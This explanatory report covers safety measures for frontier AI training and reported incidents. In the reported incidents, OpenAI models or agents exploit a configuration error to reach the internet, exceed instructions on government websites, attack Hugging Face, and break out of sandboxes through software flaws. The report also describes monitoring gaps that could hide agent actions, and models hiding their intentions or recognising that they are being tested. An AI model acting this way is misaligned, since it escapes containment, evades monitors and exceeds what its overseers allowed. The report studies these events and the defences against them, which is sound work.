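*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

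Aviation authorities have been cautious about systems that keep learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI, because evidence gathered at approval may no longer apply to a system that has since changed.

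### When training itself can do harm

All these tests and rules apply after release. They leave out training because a network that learned from stored text could do little damage while it learned. But language models now run programs and use online services during reinforcement learning. A bad habit that later training removes can still cause harm before then, and a test of the finished model would not detect it.

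According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on 20 September 2026. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. On 25 September, it disclosed that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and hours later it announced the pause. Hürriyet Daily News counts this as OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

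During an 11-day pause in training its frontier models, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, though OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outsiders have checked only some of this work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI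 training after security overhaul* (2026).

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines saying that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The guidelines borrow the idea of a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes the argument harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

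The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* sets out the technical requests:

- Use both AI agents and people to check the training data, and adjust the graders so that they penalise models for exploiting flaws in a task.
- Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which the run must stop.
- Keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there.
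- Attack the containment repeatedly, using checkpoints from the run itself.
- Store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitor actions live, and pause a run automatically before it leads to harm.

The guidelines also cover decisions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists written dissents, a statement of the remaining risks, the ability to roll back, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. After an incident, developers should look for the cause and publish what they find.

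Several of these requests apply throughout training, so they could catch a temporary swing. In the OpenAI run described earlier, where evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, a stopping level of 10% would have triggered an examination partway through. Live monitoring and automatic pauses are meant for faster changes. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice the problem, and stopping the model does not undo any outside effects it has already had.

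Few developers could afford to repeat a frontier training run twenty times, so most have to rely on earlier and smaller runs instead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company held back its largest planned RL run in August while it tested smaller ones. This approach can work for problems that develop gradually, as it did in Wortsman and colleagues' forecast, but the larger model may have abilities that the smaller ones lacked.

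thezvi considers the guidelines a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his objections is that they rely on listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when safeguards stop it or the model gives up. For a learner that is still changing, this second point matters a great deal, since failed attempts may be the only sign of a growing habit before one succeeds.

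The guidelines cover RL training but not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach by requiring a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before its public release. OpenAI also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. This limits the harm a model can cause if its behaviour swings during training. However, the model first has access to the live internet in the next stage, so good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of how it will behave there.

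That month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

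OpenAI has since proposed that the whole industry should show that its safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggests common benchmarks that combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other evaluations. Perplexity takes little compute to measure at every checkpoint. But *Copying Before Suppression* found that average prediction error can keep falling while one ability fails and recovers, so the other evaluations would have to detect such swings.
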